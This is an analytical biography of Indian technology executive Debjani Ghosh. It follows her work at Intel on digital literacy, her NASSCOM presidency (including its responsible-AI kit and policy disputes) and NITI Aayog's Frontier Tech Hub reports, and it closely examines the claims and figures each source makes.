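# Debjani Ghosh: her career at Intel, NASSCOM and NITI Aayog

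## Education and two decades at Intel, to 2017

Debjani Ghosh is an Indian technology executive who spent 21 years at the chipmaker Intel. She was then president of NASSCOM, the trade body of India's technology industry, from 2018 to 2024, and was the first woman in that post. She is now a Distinguished Fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and chief architect of its Frontier Tech Hub, which studies AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and similar technologies. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 she co-chaired the working group on AI for economic growth and social good, according to the Carnegie India podcast episode *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat*.

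Intel is an American company that designs and manufactures computer processors. Its engineering centre in India does design work for the whole company, while a separate organisation, Intel South Asia, handles sales and marketing in India and neighbouring countries. NASSCOM, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, dates from 1988. It has over 2,800 Indian and multinational members, according to the Indian School of Business profile *Debjani Ghosh*. NITI Aayog advises ministries and state governments but does not make law. Its Distinguished Fellows hold advisory posts that carry no seat on the governing body.

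### Degrees and posts

Ghosh earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Osmania University in Hyderabad and an MBA in marketing from the S.P. Jain Institute of Management and Research in Mumbai, according to *Debjani Ghosh*, NASSCOM's official profile of her as president. Neither degree is technical, and at Intel she worked in marketing and government relations rather than chip design.

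Ghosh joined Intel in 1996 as a marketing communications executive. In *Debjani Ghosh*, an essay for the women's network Lean In, she recalled telling her interviewers that she eventually wanted to be Intel's country manager in India. After a few years in various roles, she set up the company's education programme across Asia, which worked with governments and academic institutions to bring technology into teaching. In 2005 she left the programme to head marketing in Southeast Asia. She describes this as a hard choice because it meant moving to a new country and joining a group where she had no reputation, but the sales and marketing track seemed to lead to the India job. Within a year she was country manager in Malaysia, and the year after that she took charge of all Southeast Asia.

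She became managing director for sales and marketing in South Asia on 1 January 2012. Her territory covered India, Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, according to Fortune India's *Debjani Ghosh*. Intel's announcement of her appointment said the share of Indians with a PC had doubled during more than five years under her predecessor, R. Sivakumar. The announcement survives in a later archive copy, Firstpost's *Intel Appoints Debjani Ghosh As MD-Sales And Marketing, South Asia* (2017). But buyers were moving to tablets and smartphones, where Intel was weak. In Business Today's *Debjani Ghosh has been taking measures to quicken the pace*, from her first year in the job, she complained that Intel was too slow for a technology business and argued that what people did with their devices mattered more than how many they owned.

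Five years later she described the job as an attempt to find out why so few Indians used technology. She told Humans of Data (2017), a site run by the data company Atlan, that she had too little data when she started and spent a lot of time visiting customers because there was no other way to learn. She estimated that she based 60% of her decisions on intuition and 40% on whatever data she could find. She said the question had not changed since 2012, but by 2017 there was enough data to tell what was working.

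Ghosh was Intel India's first woman managing director for sales and marketing, according to *Alumni in Spotlight* (2014), published by her business school, SPJIMR. NASSCOM called her the first woman to lead Intel India, both in its profile of her and in its release when she took office there in 2018. That is true only if the sales job counts as leading Intel India, because the engineering centre had its own heads. In October 2012, Intel named Kumud Srinivasan president of Intel India, succeeding Praveen Vishakantaiah, The Hindu reported. Srinivasan took charge in January 2013 as the first woman in that job, according to Tejas, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. Ghosh had started in her own post a year earlier. Nivruti Rai succeeded Srinivasan in 2016, according to Fortune India's *Intel's Tech Transformer*. When Intel announced Rai's appointment, it put its Indian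 workforce at over 7,500 and described Rai and Ghosh as "two senior leaders at the helm".

### The Follow the Fiber pilot

In August 2012, eight months after Ghosh moved to Delhi, Intel and NASSCOM started the National Digital Literacy Mission, a campaign to teach one person in every Indian household basic computer use. Dell, Google, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and the training company NIIT joined, as did two non-profits, the Digital Empowerment Foundation and the NASSCOM Foundation. Outstanding Speakers Bureau, an agency that books Ghosh for events, calls her "the brain behind" the campaign. That may be a fair description of her role in the coalition, but the target came from the government. Governance Now's *New policy to promote IT industry in Tier II, III cities* (2011) reported that the telecom minister, Kapil Sibal, had published a draft IT policy in October 2011 that aimed for at least one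 "e-literate" person per household within ten years.

Digital Empowerment Foundation's *National Digital Literacy Mission* (2014) credits the whole coalition with the campaign's headline figure of three million people trained, while Fortune India's 2014 entry on Ghosh credits Intel alone. The one mass event with a published count, a week of volunteer teaching in ten cities in December 2012, reached about 22,000 people, so the three million figure is best treated as an unverified claim.

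Far more detail exists on a much smaller project, Intel's Follow the Fiber pilot. The government was laying a national fibre-optic network to 250,000 panchayats, or village councils, and Intel decided to send teachers wherever the cable went. The first three panchayats due to be connected were Arain in Rajasthan, Noagang in Tripura and Muthyalammapalem, a fishing village in Andhra Pradesh. The Digital Empowerment Foundation ran the pilot and described it in the *Intel-DEF Follow The Fiber Impact Report* (2013).

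The Foundation began with a baseline survey in November 2012, covering occupation, schooling, age, gender and computer skills. It then opened a centre in each village with 10 to 15 devices, apparently including printers, scanners and cameras as well as laptops and tablets. Six master trainers, two per village, taught Intel's own beginners' course, Easy Steps. Each learner was to have 30 to 45 hours of teaching, in sessions of 45 minutes to an hour that the trainers scheduled around work and chores, and received a certificate of participation at the end. The exercise took about ten months, and power cuts made it slower than planned. If two learners shared each of Arain's 15 computers, teaching 1,036 people for 30 hours each would take about three and a half hours a day, every day, for ten months, which is a heavy but possible load for the machines.

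The Foundation reported that it had "brought 100% digital literacy in all three locations", meaning that one person in each household had taken the course, 1,669 people in all. In Arain, which has a population of 6,149, about one resident in six took part. Even by the Foundation's definition, the 100% figure is doubtful, because the report gives two different sizes for every village.

| Village | People trained, one per household | Families in the report's village description | Women among those trained |
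|---|---|---|---|
| Arain | 1,036 | about 2,000 | 528 |
| Noagang | 353 | 409 | 195 |
| Muthyalammapalem | 280 | 454 | 126 |
| All three | 1,669 | about 2,860 | 849 |

If the village descriptions are right, the pilot reached about 58% of households. It is hard to tell which set of figures to trust. Given Arain's population, the first count implies six people per household and the second implies three.

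Before the course, about 4% of people across the villages had basic computer skills, though the report also gives 8% for people who could make any use of technology. After it, over 98% of learners could search the web, 78% had created an email address and about 61% had started using social networks. The 98% looks like an unweighted average of three village percentages. Arain supplied 62% of the learners and scored 95% on knowledge of Google, so the share of all learners would be below 97% even if the other two villages had scored 100%. The baseline also puts mobile phone use at 94% across the villages and 6% in Muthyalammapalem, which cannot both be true, and women are 52% of learners in the text but 51% in the table.

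The main result still holds. People with almost no experience of computers learned to do simple things on them. Arain had no internet service before the pilot, and nobody in the other two villages had an email address, so the learners most probably picked up these skills at the centres. The evidence for the larger claims about jobs, incomes and girls' confidence is much weaker. The Foundation ran the training, carried out the survey and published the results, and it lists Intel among its partners, although another non-profit, Open Knowledge Community, reviewed the report. The study had no comparison group, and broadband, computers and teachers all arrived at once. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of broadband, or know how many of the young graduates who found data-entry work would have found it anyway. The report also doesn't include a later survey to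 check whether the skills lasted.

The evidence on jobs and incomes consists of individual stories, and their details vary between accounts. In the Foundation's report, a pickle maker in Noagang raised her income from Rs 500 to almost Rs 1,300 after learning to advertise on Facebook. Ghosh told the same story in a column for the newspaper DNA, but there the woman's self-help group went from Rs 500 to Rs 2,000 a month per member. Ghosh also wrote that she was proudest that more than half of the families, when asked to nominate whoever would make best use of the training, had picked a woman or a girl. The table narrowly supports that claim. But the Foundation explained that many villagers were day labourers who would have lost wages by attending, so families sent students and women who stayed at home. In Arain, 75% of the learners were students and 2% were labourers.

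That gap matters because the people with most to gain from market prices or weather forecasts were the least able to come. In her column, Ghosh describes a course designed around what farmers, housewives and officials wanted to do, instead of the usual lessons in common software. This was an early form of her later argument that technology should start from the problem. The course was more mixed in practice. In its report, the Foundation dismisses the idea of teaching a farmer presentation skills, yet records that 91% of Arain's learners had learned PowerPoint.

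### Intel's interest, and the government schemes

Intel stood to gain if more Indians bought computers, and Ghosh ran its sales. She did not think this disqualified the company, as long as it was open about its purpose. "You cannot have a hidden agenda," she told Humans of Data. She argued that officials would not go out of their way for a company that was only building its brand, which it could hire an agency to do. But they would help if they believed Intel wanted technology to work for villages, because they wanted the same thing. She was also sure that nothing in India reached large scale without the state. Her account reasonably explains why officials cooperated, but Intel still had an interest in the campaign and was visible in it. The course carried the company's name, and Ghosh's own column called the mission "Intel led".

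The central government took up the idea in March 2014, when it approved a Scheme for IT Mass Literacy, which it then renamed the National Digital Literacy Mission. *Computer Education* (2014), a reply to parliament from the Ministry of Human Resource Development, describes the design, which shares several features with the pilot besides the name. Each family chose one member to be trained, and officials hoped to cover whole blocks (subdivisions of a district) and declare them "100% digitally literate". Companies and charities were to train 100,000 of the first million learners at their own expense. The government also added an examination by an outside agency, which the pilot had lacked.

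Intel's role in this is less certain than Ghosh's admirers suggest. She wrote in DNA that the Department of Electronics and Information Technology had accepted the campaign's recommendations. In its reply, the ministry traced the household target to the national IT policy of 2012 and did not mention the pilot. The campaign appears to have supplied the name, a trial run and some pressure for a goal the government already had.

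A second scheme, Digital Saksharta Abhiyan (DISHA, "digital literacy campaign"), followed in December 2014. *e-Literacy* (2015), from the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, gives the two schemes a combined target of 5.25 million people and a budget of Rs 4.77 billion, or about Rs 910 per person. *Implementation of NDLM* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, reports that they trained 5.37 million people, around 42% of them rural. The same document's state-by-state tables add up to 8.8 million. The smaller number may count only those who passed the examination.

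In 2017, the year Ghosh left Intel, the government began a far larger rural scheme, PMGDISHA, which again trained one person per household. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *PMGDISHA* (2024) shows that the scheme had trained 63.9 million people by its close in March 2024, against a target of 60 million, and that 47.8 million of them had earned the certificate. In an official evaluation by the Indian Institute of Public Administration, more than 55% of respondents cited a direct benefit to their livelihoods, though this was again self-reported. When the ministry explained in 2025 why it had ended the scheme, it cited the spread of smartphones and a national survey in which 78% of people aged 15 to 24 could send a message with an attachment. Many of them could have learned to do that by using a phone rather than by taking a course.

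### The startup challenge, outside posts and departure

Ghosh's other large project with the government was a competition for inventors. In April 2015, Intel and the Department of Science and Technology launched the Innovate for Digital India challenge to support Digital India, the government's programme to make public services and connectivity available to everyone (Intel, 2015). The challenge offered Rs 15 million in grants for devices that ordinary citizens could use easily and for mobile versions of government services. It drew 1,913 entries, according to MyGov's *Top 10 Finalists of Digital Innovation Challenge* (2015), a post on the government's citizen-engagement site. Twenty teams spent 12 weeks in Pune building prototypes, and a jury and an online vote cut them to ten, which were each to receive Rs 500,000. The teams built on Intel's chip architecture, so the company was also recruiting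 developers.

The second round drew 797 entries, MyGov (2016) reported, fewer than half as many as the first. Its three winners, two in healthcare and one in waste management, received Rs 500,000 each, according to MyGov. These figures do not show whether any of the products reached the public, which was the aim Ghosh had announced at the launch.

By then she was well known in the industry's associations. She chaired the IT committee of FICCI, a national business federation, and sat on NASSCOM's executive council. In July 2015 she became president of MAIT, the trade body for computer hardware makers, and was the first woman to hold the post in its 32 years, according to Business Standard's *Debjani Ghosh takes charge as new MAIT President* (2015). She later joined the India advisory board of the network equipment maker Cisco; International Business Times India listed her as a member in November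 2017. Cisco set up the board to help it find business in Digital India, according to Voice&Data's *Cisco sets up board to tap Digital India opportunities*.

Business Today named her one of India's most powerful businesswomen in 2012. Deccan Herald reported that Fortune India added her to its own list of 50 the same year. Fortune India then ranked her 21st in 2013 and 15th in 2014. Her speaker agency gives her rank for 2017 as 11th. It also says she was in Fortune India's top 20 for five consecutive years since 2012, but she ranked 21st in 2013.

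Intel announced in February 2017 that she would leave by the end of March and that Prakash Mallya, who ran its data-centre business in Asia, would succeed her. According to the email to staff, quoted in Firstpost's *Intel India Managing Director Debjani Ghosh set to depart* (2017), she wanted to give more time to Digital India. In the quoted passages, Intel praised her passion and commitment but gave no sales or adoption figures, whereas it had credited Sivakumar with doubling PC penetration. A year later she was president of NASSCOM.

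## President of NASSCOM, 2018–2024

NASSCOM named Ghosh its next president on 10 November 2017, about nine months after she resigned from Intel. She argued in Firstpost's *NASSCOM appoints former Managing Director of Intel South Asia Debjani Ghosh* (2017) that no other forum was as well placed to drive India's IT agenda. She took office on 2 April 2018 as NASSCOM's fifth president, according to NASSCOM (2019).

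NASSCOM's president works full-time and runs its permanent staff, while the chair rotates among executives of member companies, who continue to run their own firms. Raman Roy was chair when Ghosh arrived. She succeeded R. Chandrashekhar, who had been president for five years, and stayed for more than six. Her duties were to find new areas of growth for the industry and to work with governments on policy, according to her profile at the Indian School of Business.

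NASSCOM had over 2,100 member companies when she was appointed, according to Quartz's *India's male-dominated IT industry will finally be represented by a woman*. In Deloitte's *Ignite your AI curiosity with Debjani Ghosh*, an interview five years into the job, she described the members as big Indian outsourcing firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, smaller Indian companies, start-ups, and multinationals with operations in India. All of them want trained graduates and predictable rules, but they have less in common when some compete with others or depend on them to reach customers.

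### Growth, skills and slogans

Ghosh had three priorities, according to Storyboard18: retraining workers, strengthening innovation, and working with foreign governments to open new markets for Indian firms. The News Minute reported that NASSCOM put the industry's annual revenue at $167 billion when she started, and that the figure was $250 billion by July 2024, near the end of her term. That is about 7% growth a year before inflation, but the first figure is for "IT-BPM" (software services and outsourced office work) and the second for the "technology industry", so they may not cover quite the same companies.

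Little of this growth can be attributed to Ghosh. The revenue came from thousands of firms, whose clients mostly didn't consider NASSCOM when buying. It grew fastest during the pandemic, when companies around the world were moving their work online. Revenue rose by about 8% a year to $227 billion in 2022, and by about 5% a year after that. A trade body can help with rules and training, but nobody can say how much slower the industry would have grown with a different NASSCOM president.

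Her main skills project was Future Skills. In her farewell statement, she called it the largest public-private retraining initiative ever, but didn't say how many people had finished a course or found better work because of it. She was sceptical of the usual corporate approach, in which the training department gives everyone a list of compulsory courses. She told Deloitte that everyone at NASSCOM, herself included, kept a journal of what they were learning, and that the year-end performance review was only about that.

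The search for new markets had an obvious motive, since the United States was the industry's largest market and President Trump was restricting foreign workers as Ghosh took over. She told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Indian technology firms had created about half a million jobs in the United States in 2018 and contributed $57 billion to its GDP. These figures are evidence against the charge that Indian firms only take American jobs, but they don't show how many of the jobs would have existed anyway.

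She is also known for two slogans. "Techade", a blend of "tech" and "decade", stands for the idea that technology would go from merely aiding business to being the basis of how people live and work. NASSCOM coined the word under her leadership, in 2020 according to her official profile or in 2019 according to her World Economic Forum profile. "Think Digital, Think India" was a strategy for making India the first country that comes to mind for digital talent and innovation.

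NASSCOM's most concrete work in those years was its response to Covid-19. Ghosh told Deloitte that the industry moved 90% of its workforce to home working within ten days, and that NASSCOM made this possible by working with the government to change a regulation. She also said that more than 30 companies, working under NASSCOM, built a free data platform to help the central and state governments manage their response to the virus. A trade body is well suited to both tasks, since no single company could easily have spoken for the whole industry or brought its competitors together. This account is Ghosh's own, and she did not say how many governments used the platform.

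### Women in technology

Before she took office, Ghosh promised to do something about the number of women leaving the industry. Business Standard reported in February 2018 that the industry employed about four million people, nearly a third of them women, and that no woman had ever headed one of India's largest IT services companies. Ghosh said engineering colleges had enrolled men and women in equal numbers for years, so the supply of graduates was "clearly not the problem". A 2017 NASSCOM survey of 55 companies had found that firms struggled to keep women after maternity leave and that women progressed more slowly than men who had started at the same age.

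By 2022 women were 36% of the workforce, or more than 1.8 million people, according to figures Ghosh gave the Council on Foreign Relations. That implies a total of about five million, so women filled roughly half of the million or so jobs the industry had added. But companies may simply have hired more women, so the increase does not show that fewer were leaving, which had been her aim. She said in the same interview that women were about half of new recruits and that many left when they married or had children. She called this a "leaky pipeline" and doubted that the industry would ever fully solve it. She advised chief executives to let women take time off at those points and come back.

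She was more optimistic about leadership. "Leadership is not going to be a man's role," she said in Axios' *Why women will lead the tech industry's future* (2018). She said bias in meetings lasts about five minutes and that she handles it by preparing "like crazy", according to SheThePeople's *Debjani Ghosh, President NASSCOM, On Women In Tech And Gender Bias*. Preparation may work for a senior executive, but it doesn't much help a woman whose employer has no job for her after maternity leave.

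Several of her honours from these years were specifically for women. In January 2018, before she started at NASSCOM, the President of India honoured her under the First Ladies programme for women pioneers in their fields. Vogue named her Tech Leader of the Year in 2020, and the magazine Fe:maleOneZero put her on its "40 over 40" list of inspiring women in 2022. She also appears on a list of the 100 most influential women in UK-India relations.

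### The responsible AI kit and guidelines

NASSCOM launched its Responsible AI Resource Kit in October 2022. The kit was meant to help companies in any industry develop and use AI under stated principles such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. The partners included Microsoft, IBM Research, Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services and the analytics company Fractal, according to Gupta's *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*. OpenGov Asia reported that Abhishek Singh, a senior official of the National e-Governance Division, launched the kit. Ghosh's World Economic Forum profile says that NASSCOM made it a priority under her guidance.

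A company that adopts the kit checks its own AI systems for ethical problems while building them and again once they are in use. The kit also recommends management structures for handling the risks. Fractal's contributors told INDIAai, the government's AI portal, that an organisation's leaders might want to be responsible while the analysts doing the daily work gave it little thought, so the contributors tried to turn each principle into a behaviour. For example, "human centricity" means thinking about the people affected first, and "explainability" means that nothing stays hidden in a black box.

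Ghosh explained the reasoning to Deloitte using bias as an example. She thinks nobody can eradicate bias, because people will always have it, but that most of it is unconscious and most people will correct it once they see it. She therefore thinks a company should add checkpoints at every stage from design to marketing, not only where engineers handle the data. This is sensible advice when staff have overlooked a problem, but it is weaker when fixing the problem would cost money, because the company is judging a product it wants to sell.

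On 6 June 2023 NASSCOM added guidelines for generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video. The guidelines list harms such as misinformation, copyright infringement, loss of privacy and job losses, and set out duties for researchers, developers and users. Frontline reported that NASSCOM wrote them after consulting universities, companies and civil society. Haswani reports in *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines for Responsible Generative AI Practices* that, under the guidelines, developers should assess risks thoroughly and oversee a system internally throughout its life. They should also publish technical information, follow data protection and intellectual property rules, explain outputs when the stakes are high, and give people a way to complain.

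All of this is voluntary, and a company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty. NASSCOM describes the kit on its responsible AI page as "self-regulation guidance and tools". MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) noted that India had no specific legislation on the subject, so the guidelines could help developers work out good practice, but questioned whether and how companies would implement them.

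Fractal's contributors hoped that thousands of Indian companies would adopt the kit's practices within months. There is no good evidence that many did, and I know of no published count of adopters or audit of what they changed.

Ghosh told Deloitte that AI in a company has to be measurable, because "if you can't measure it, it's absolutely not real". The kit does not yet have measurable results.

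Ghosh did not argue against regulating AI, but she said companies should act before any law required it. "You can't wait to be regulated to show you're trustworthy," she told Deloitte. On cybersecurity she went further, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that a strong regulatory framework was needed, with global corporations playing a key role. NASSCOM kept to the voluntary approach for AI. In November 2024 it published another voluntary framework, this time for developers, according to Digital Terminal's *Nasscom Launches Developer’s Playbook to Champion Responsible AI in India*.

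### The draft Digital Competition Bill

NASSCOM was also cautious about new competition law for digital companies. Under India's Competition Act of 2002, the Competition Commission mostly investigates a company after the alleged harm. In March 2024 a government committee proposed "ex-ante" rules, which would bind the largest digital firms in advance and bar them from, for example, favouring their own products in rankings or forcing customers to take one service with another. SOMO, a research group critical of the companies, says in *Big Tech Lobbying in India* that the proposal was modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act.

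NASSCOM submitted its objections on 15 May 2024, the last day for comments. Its *Feedback on the Committee on Digital Competition Law Report* (2024) noted the committee's complaints that investigations take too long and that remedies are narrow, but argued that the government should first try to fix these problems within the existing law. NASSCOM wanted evidence from Indian markets that new rules were necessary, and an analysis of how they would affect start-ups and small firms. According to Surabhi's *Digital Competition Bill* (2024), it also proposed more technical experts for the Competition Commission and dedicated benches to hear appeals. USISPF's *Stakeholders Complain About Misrepresentation On Digital Competition Bill* reported that NASSCOM also complained that the committee had wrongly listed it as a supporter of ex-ante rules.

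Forty Indian start-ups disagreed with NASSCOM, mainly over whether India needed the law soon. In a letter published by Storyboard18 (2024), they told the government that dominant platforms had long shaped the rules of the market to their own advantage, that a year of consultation was enough, and that more delay would only help Big Tech. They agreed with NASSCOM that the size thresholds were too low and could catch growing Indian companies.

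Some founders accused the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), a separate trade body from NASSCOM, of siding with foreign Big Tech. Rohan Verma, chief executive of the mapping company MapmyIndia, called IAMAI's views "anti-Indian and pro-foreign Big Tech", Business Standard reported. In June 2024 several companies complained that IAMAI's submission on the bill mostly reflected the views of a minority of its members, according to Rediff's *Matrimony.com, Sharechat Oppose IAMAI's Digital Competition Bill Stance*. In their letter, the forty start-ups blamed Big Tech for the delay and did not criticise NASSCOM by name. But NASSCOM's own members were divided, and one of the signatories, Sriram Subramanya, chaired its council for small and medium-sized companies.

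NASSCOM had a good argument about the evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the ministry may have had difficulty assessing the bill's impact because digital markets are hard to separate from offline ones. But some of NASSCOM's requests would have helped the largest firms regardless of what a study found. It wanted to drop the limits on how those firms use data, remove cloud services and video-sharing platforms from the list of covered services, and reduce the penalties. Google and Microsoft have seats on its executive council. That doesn't prove they dictated the submission, since the rules could have covered large Indian firms too, but it helps explain why the start-ups suspected a delaying tactic.

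Ghosh's own role is unclear. As president, she shares responsibility for the organisation's position, but Ashish Aggarwal, NASSCOM's head of public policy, was the one who defended it in the press.

The government eventually accepted the argument for more evidence, telling parliament in August 2025 that it needed market studies before proceeding with the bill, according to TaxGuru (2025). SOMO describes this as a withdrawal and credits intensive lobbying, but it names IAMAI and American business groups, not NASSCOM. Outlook Business' *Need for Ex-Ante Framework to Regulate Digital Markets Urgent as Ever* reported that a group of founders wrote to the finance minister in September, saying the need for ex-ante rules was as urgent as ever. The ministry commissioned a study in November 2025 to test the thresholds and the effects on start-ups, and it was still under way in August 2026, according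 to ACT (2026), a technology trade association taking part in it.

### Karnataka's jobs quota, and her successor

The second dispute of 2024 ended much faster. On 15 July the cabinet of Karnataka, the state whose capital is Bengaluru, approved a bill reserving 50% of management jobs and 75% of other jobs in private companies for local candidates, according to Deccan Herald. The state government wanted to improve local people's chances of getting jobs. NASSCOM called the bill "deeply disturbing" and asked the government to withdraw it.

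NASSCOM mainly argued that companies would leave if they could not find enough skilled local staff. It said that technology contributed almost a quarter of Karnataka's GDP, and that the state had around 11,000 start-ups and over 30% of the offices that multinationals run in India to do their own technology work. These figures indicate how much the state had to lose, but not whether local people were getting a fair share of the jobs, which was the bill's concern. To address that, NASSCOM proposed attracting talent from everywhere while investing in training within the state, Swarajya reported.

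The threat to leave was at least plausible. A minister in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh promptly invited NASSCOM's members to move to Visakhapatnam, with "no restrictions" on hiring, according to The South First. Madhavan (2024) argued in *Shaky law, unsound for investment in Karnataka* that the bill might also violate the Constitution.

Karnataka's chief minister, Siddaramaiah, put the bill on hold on 17 July, the same day NASSCOM's statement appeared in the press, according to The South First's *Why Karnataka put Bill reserving jobs for Kannadigas in private firms* (2024). NASSCOM was part of a wider backlash, so its statement probably contributed to the decision but was not the only cause. The statement came from NASSCOM and its members collectively, so Ghosh's personal role is again hard to establish.

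In August 2024 NASSCOM named Rajesh Nambiar Ghosh's successor. He left his job as India head of the IT services company Cognizant to take the post. By then Ghosh was working at NITI Aayog. In her farewell statement, she said her dream was to see India become a global leader in frontier technologies.

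## The Frontier Tech Hub at NITI Aayog, since 2024

NASSCOM named Ghosh's successor on 21 August 2024. Its statement already described her as a Distinguished Fellow at NITI Aayog and said her term as president would end in November, according to Electronics Buzz's *Rajesh Nambiar Appointed as nasscom President Designate*. Shinde's *Rajesh Nambiar appointed nasscom president-designate, succeeds Ghosh* gives the same month. She therefore held both posts for at least ten weeks, leading the technology industry's main lobby while advising the government on technology.

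NITI Aayog had taken fellows from private practice before. Bar and Bench reported that V. Lakshmikumaran, one of four distinguished fellows appointed together for a one-year term, was the managing partner of a law firm and advised companies on tax and trade disputes. People working in an industry know things that officials don't, but NASSCOM regularly asks the government for favourable rules, and in the months before the overlap it had opposed both the draft competition bill and Karnataka's jobs quota. The potential conflict of interest continued after November, because NASSCOM helped write one of the most prominent reports from Ghosh's new unit.

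Ghosh was still a Distinguished Fellow on 17 November 2026, according to IANS's *AI era demands leadership as mission focused on human benefit* (2026). Her profile on the website of NAMTECH, an engineering institute, also lists her on the boards of Karmayogi Bharat, a government company that trains civil servants online, and the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of India's central bank that works on financial technology. Her speaker agency's profile lists the same two seats, but the profiles are so alike that they probably come from one biography. NAMTECH's profile doesn't list any position for her at the institute.

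### A small team with large partners

The Frontier Tech Hub tries to anticipate large shifts in technology and prepare India for them, with attention to growth, supply chains and national security. NITI Aayog's *NITI Frontier Tech Hub* sets out three operating principles: to be a trusted partner for ministries and states, to find the best experts wherever they work, and to focus on "activation and impact". The Hub began with a paper on what quantum computing means for national security, according to Construction World's *NITI Aayog Launches Frontier Tech Hub*. The Hub calls itself an "action tank", but like the rest of NITI Aayog it can only advise, so others have to carry out most of what it recommends.

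In August 2026 NITI Aayog listed thirteen people on the Hub's team: Ghosh, two lead architects (one of them an army officer), a programme architect on secondment from industry, five consultants and four young professionals. This team is too small to write detailed plans for AI, quantum computing, manufacturing and farming alone, so it relies heavily on outside partners. NITI Aayog had already issued rules for working with companies and other outside bodies in its *Framework of Networking and Partnership with various Organisations* (2022). The Hub works with over 100 experts on ten-year plans for more than 20 sectors, according to India Shipping News' *NITI Aayog releases a Roadmap*.

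The Hub also produces a technology scan for the Prime Minister's Office every six months, looking five to ten years ahead. Ghosh presented a short version in April 2026 to senior civil servants at their training academy in Mussoorie. Anand S's *The Decade That Will Decide Everything* describes the talk in detail but gets her former job wrong. The Hub had analysed more than 10,000 "patterns" in technology and reduced them to eight trends. It recommended that India concentrate on AI, biotechnology, computing and energy.

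One slide estimated that AI would be worth $17–26 trillion to the world economy by 2035, with 80% going to the United States and China. Ghosh wanted India to get 10%, half of what would be left for the rest of the world. The accuracy of earlier scans would be a better test of a forecast like this than the number of patterns behind it, and the Hub is now old enough to start checking.

The Hub's other regular product is the Frontier Tech Repository, a collection of Indian projects that already use new technology. The Hub is building it with the news site The Better India. Each entry is meant to give the problem, the measured result and the chances of repeating that result elsewhere. The Hub launched the repository alongside its first large AI report, according to *NITI Aayog Launches AI Roadmap to Power 8% Growth Ambition* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

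The consultancy McKinsey drafted that report, according to *Gauging AI impact on growth, job losses* (Padaki and Roychoudhury, 2025). The Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) and Deloitte worked on the manufacturing roadmap, according to Outlook Business' *NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub Rolls Out Roadmap for Leadership*, and IBM worked on the quantum one. The table shows five of the main reports.

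| Date | Subject | Headline figure or aim | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI and economic growth | Growth of 8% a year | McKinsey |
| October 2025 | Jobs in the AI economy | 1.5 million jobs lost, or up to 4 million created, by 2031 | Boston Consulting Group (BCG), NASSCOM |
| Late 2025 | Advanced manufacturing | Over 25% of GDP and more than 100 million jobs by 2035 | CII, Deloitte |
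| Late 2025 | Quantum technology | A leading "quantum-powered economy" by 2035 | IBM |
| February 2026 | Technology services | Annual revenue of $750–850 billion by 2035 | McKinsey and Tech Mahindra, through the expert council |

The Hub has also published on AI for social development, agriculture, digital public infrastructure and data centres.

These partners know their subjects, but several sell what the reports recommend. IBM builds quantum computers, and the consultancies advise companies on adopting AI. Their commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check how the Hub arrived at them.

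The growth report is about closing the gap between India's current growth rate and 8%. It estimates that faster adoption of AI in industry would close 30–35% of the gap, AI in research 20–30% and a stronger technology services industry 15–20%. If these are all shares of the same gap, they add up to 65–85%, so AI would not close all of it even if everything went to plan. At the launch, NITI Aayog's chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, People Matters reported. A month later, the Hub published a report that described a net gain in jobs as only one of two possible outcomes.

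### The roadmap on jobs

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) covers technology workers, including those employed in other industries, and customer service workers. In 2023 India had 7.5 to 8 million technology jobs and 2 to 2.5 million customer service jobs. The roadmap projects that by 2031 these will fall to 6 million and 1.8 million if India does little, or rise to 10 million and 3.1 million if it acts well.

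The analysis starts with BCG's study of more than 35 pilot projects at its clients, which found that generative AI raised productivity in software development by 10–20% overall. Productivity rose by 15–25% in writing code, testing and documentation, but by at most 10% in gathering requirements and deploying the finished product. For simple applications, such as a dashboard, the gain could be 50–60%. In running networks and infrastructure, it was less than 10%. These pilots date from 2025 or earlier, and AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the figures are probably too low now.

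The roadmap then describes how this affects particular workers. A junior tester mostly designs and runs test cases, which AI can do. A first-line support agent resets accounts and routes requests, and according to the roadmap, AI can already replace that person "seamlessly". More senior testers and support staff keep the parts of the job that need judgement or patience with customers. Companies might therefore shrink evenly at every level, or they might lose mainly entry-level jobs. Losing mainly entry-level jobs would create a problem that the roadmap doesn't solve, because senior engineers usually start out as junior ones.

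The roadmap's job totals instead depend directly on two assumptions: that IT services revenue will grow by 3–9% a year, and that the price clients pay per full-time worker will rise by 5–8% a year. The industry needs more people when revenue grows faster than the price per worker, and fewer when it grows more slowly.

NITI Aayog does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Start with 8 million workers and allow six years of growth up to 2031. The worst combination is slow revenue growth and fast-rising prices:

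8 million × (1.03 ÷ 1.08)⁶ ≈ 6.0 million

The best combination is the reverse:

8 million × (1.09 ÷ 1.05)⁶ ≈ 10.0 million

These match the published totals. If the Hub calculated them this way, the two scenarios are the ends of two assumed ranges, not estimates of what happens with and without government action, because no term in the sum represents a policy.

The good scenario is also hard to reconcile with the advice. It requires the price per worker to rise by only 5% a year, but retraining is meant to move people into work that clients pay more for. If the price rose by 8% a year and revenue by 9%, there would be about 8.5 million technology jobs in 2031, a gain of half a million instead of two million. Those jobs might well be better paid, which would suit Ghosh's aim of raising income per person, but they would not amount to the jobs boom in the headline.

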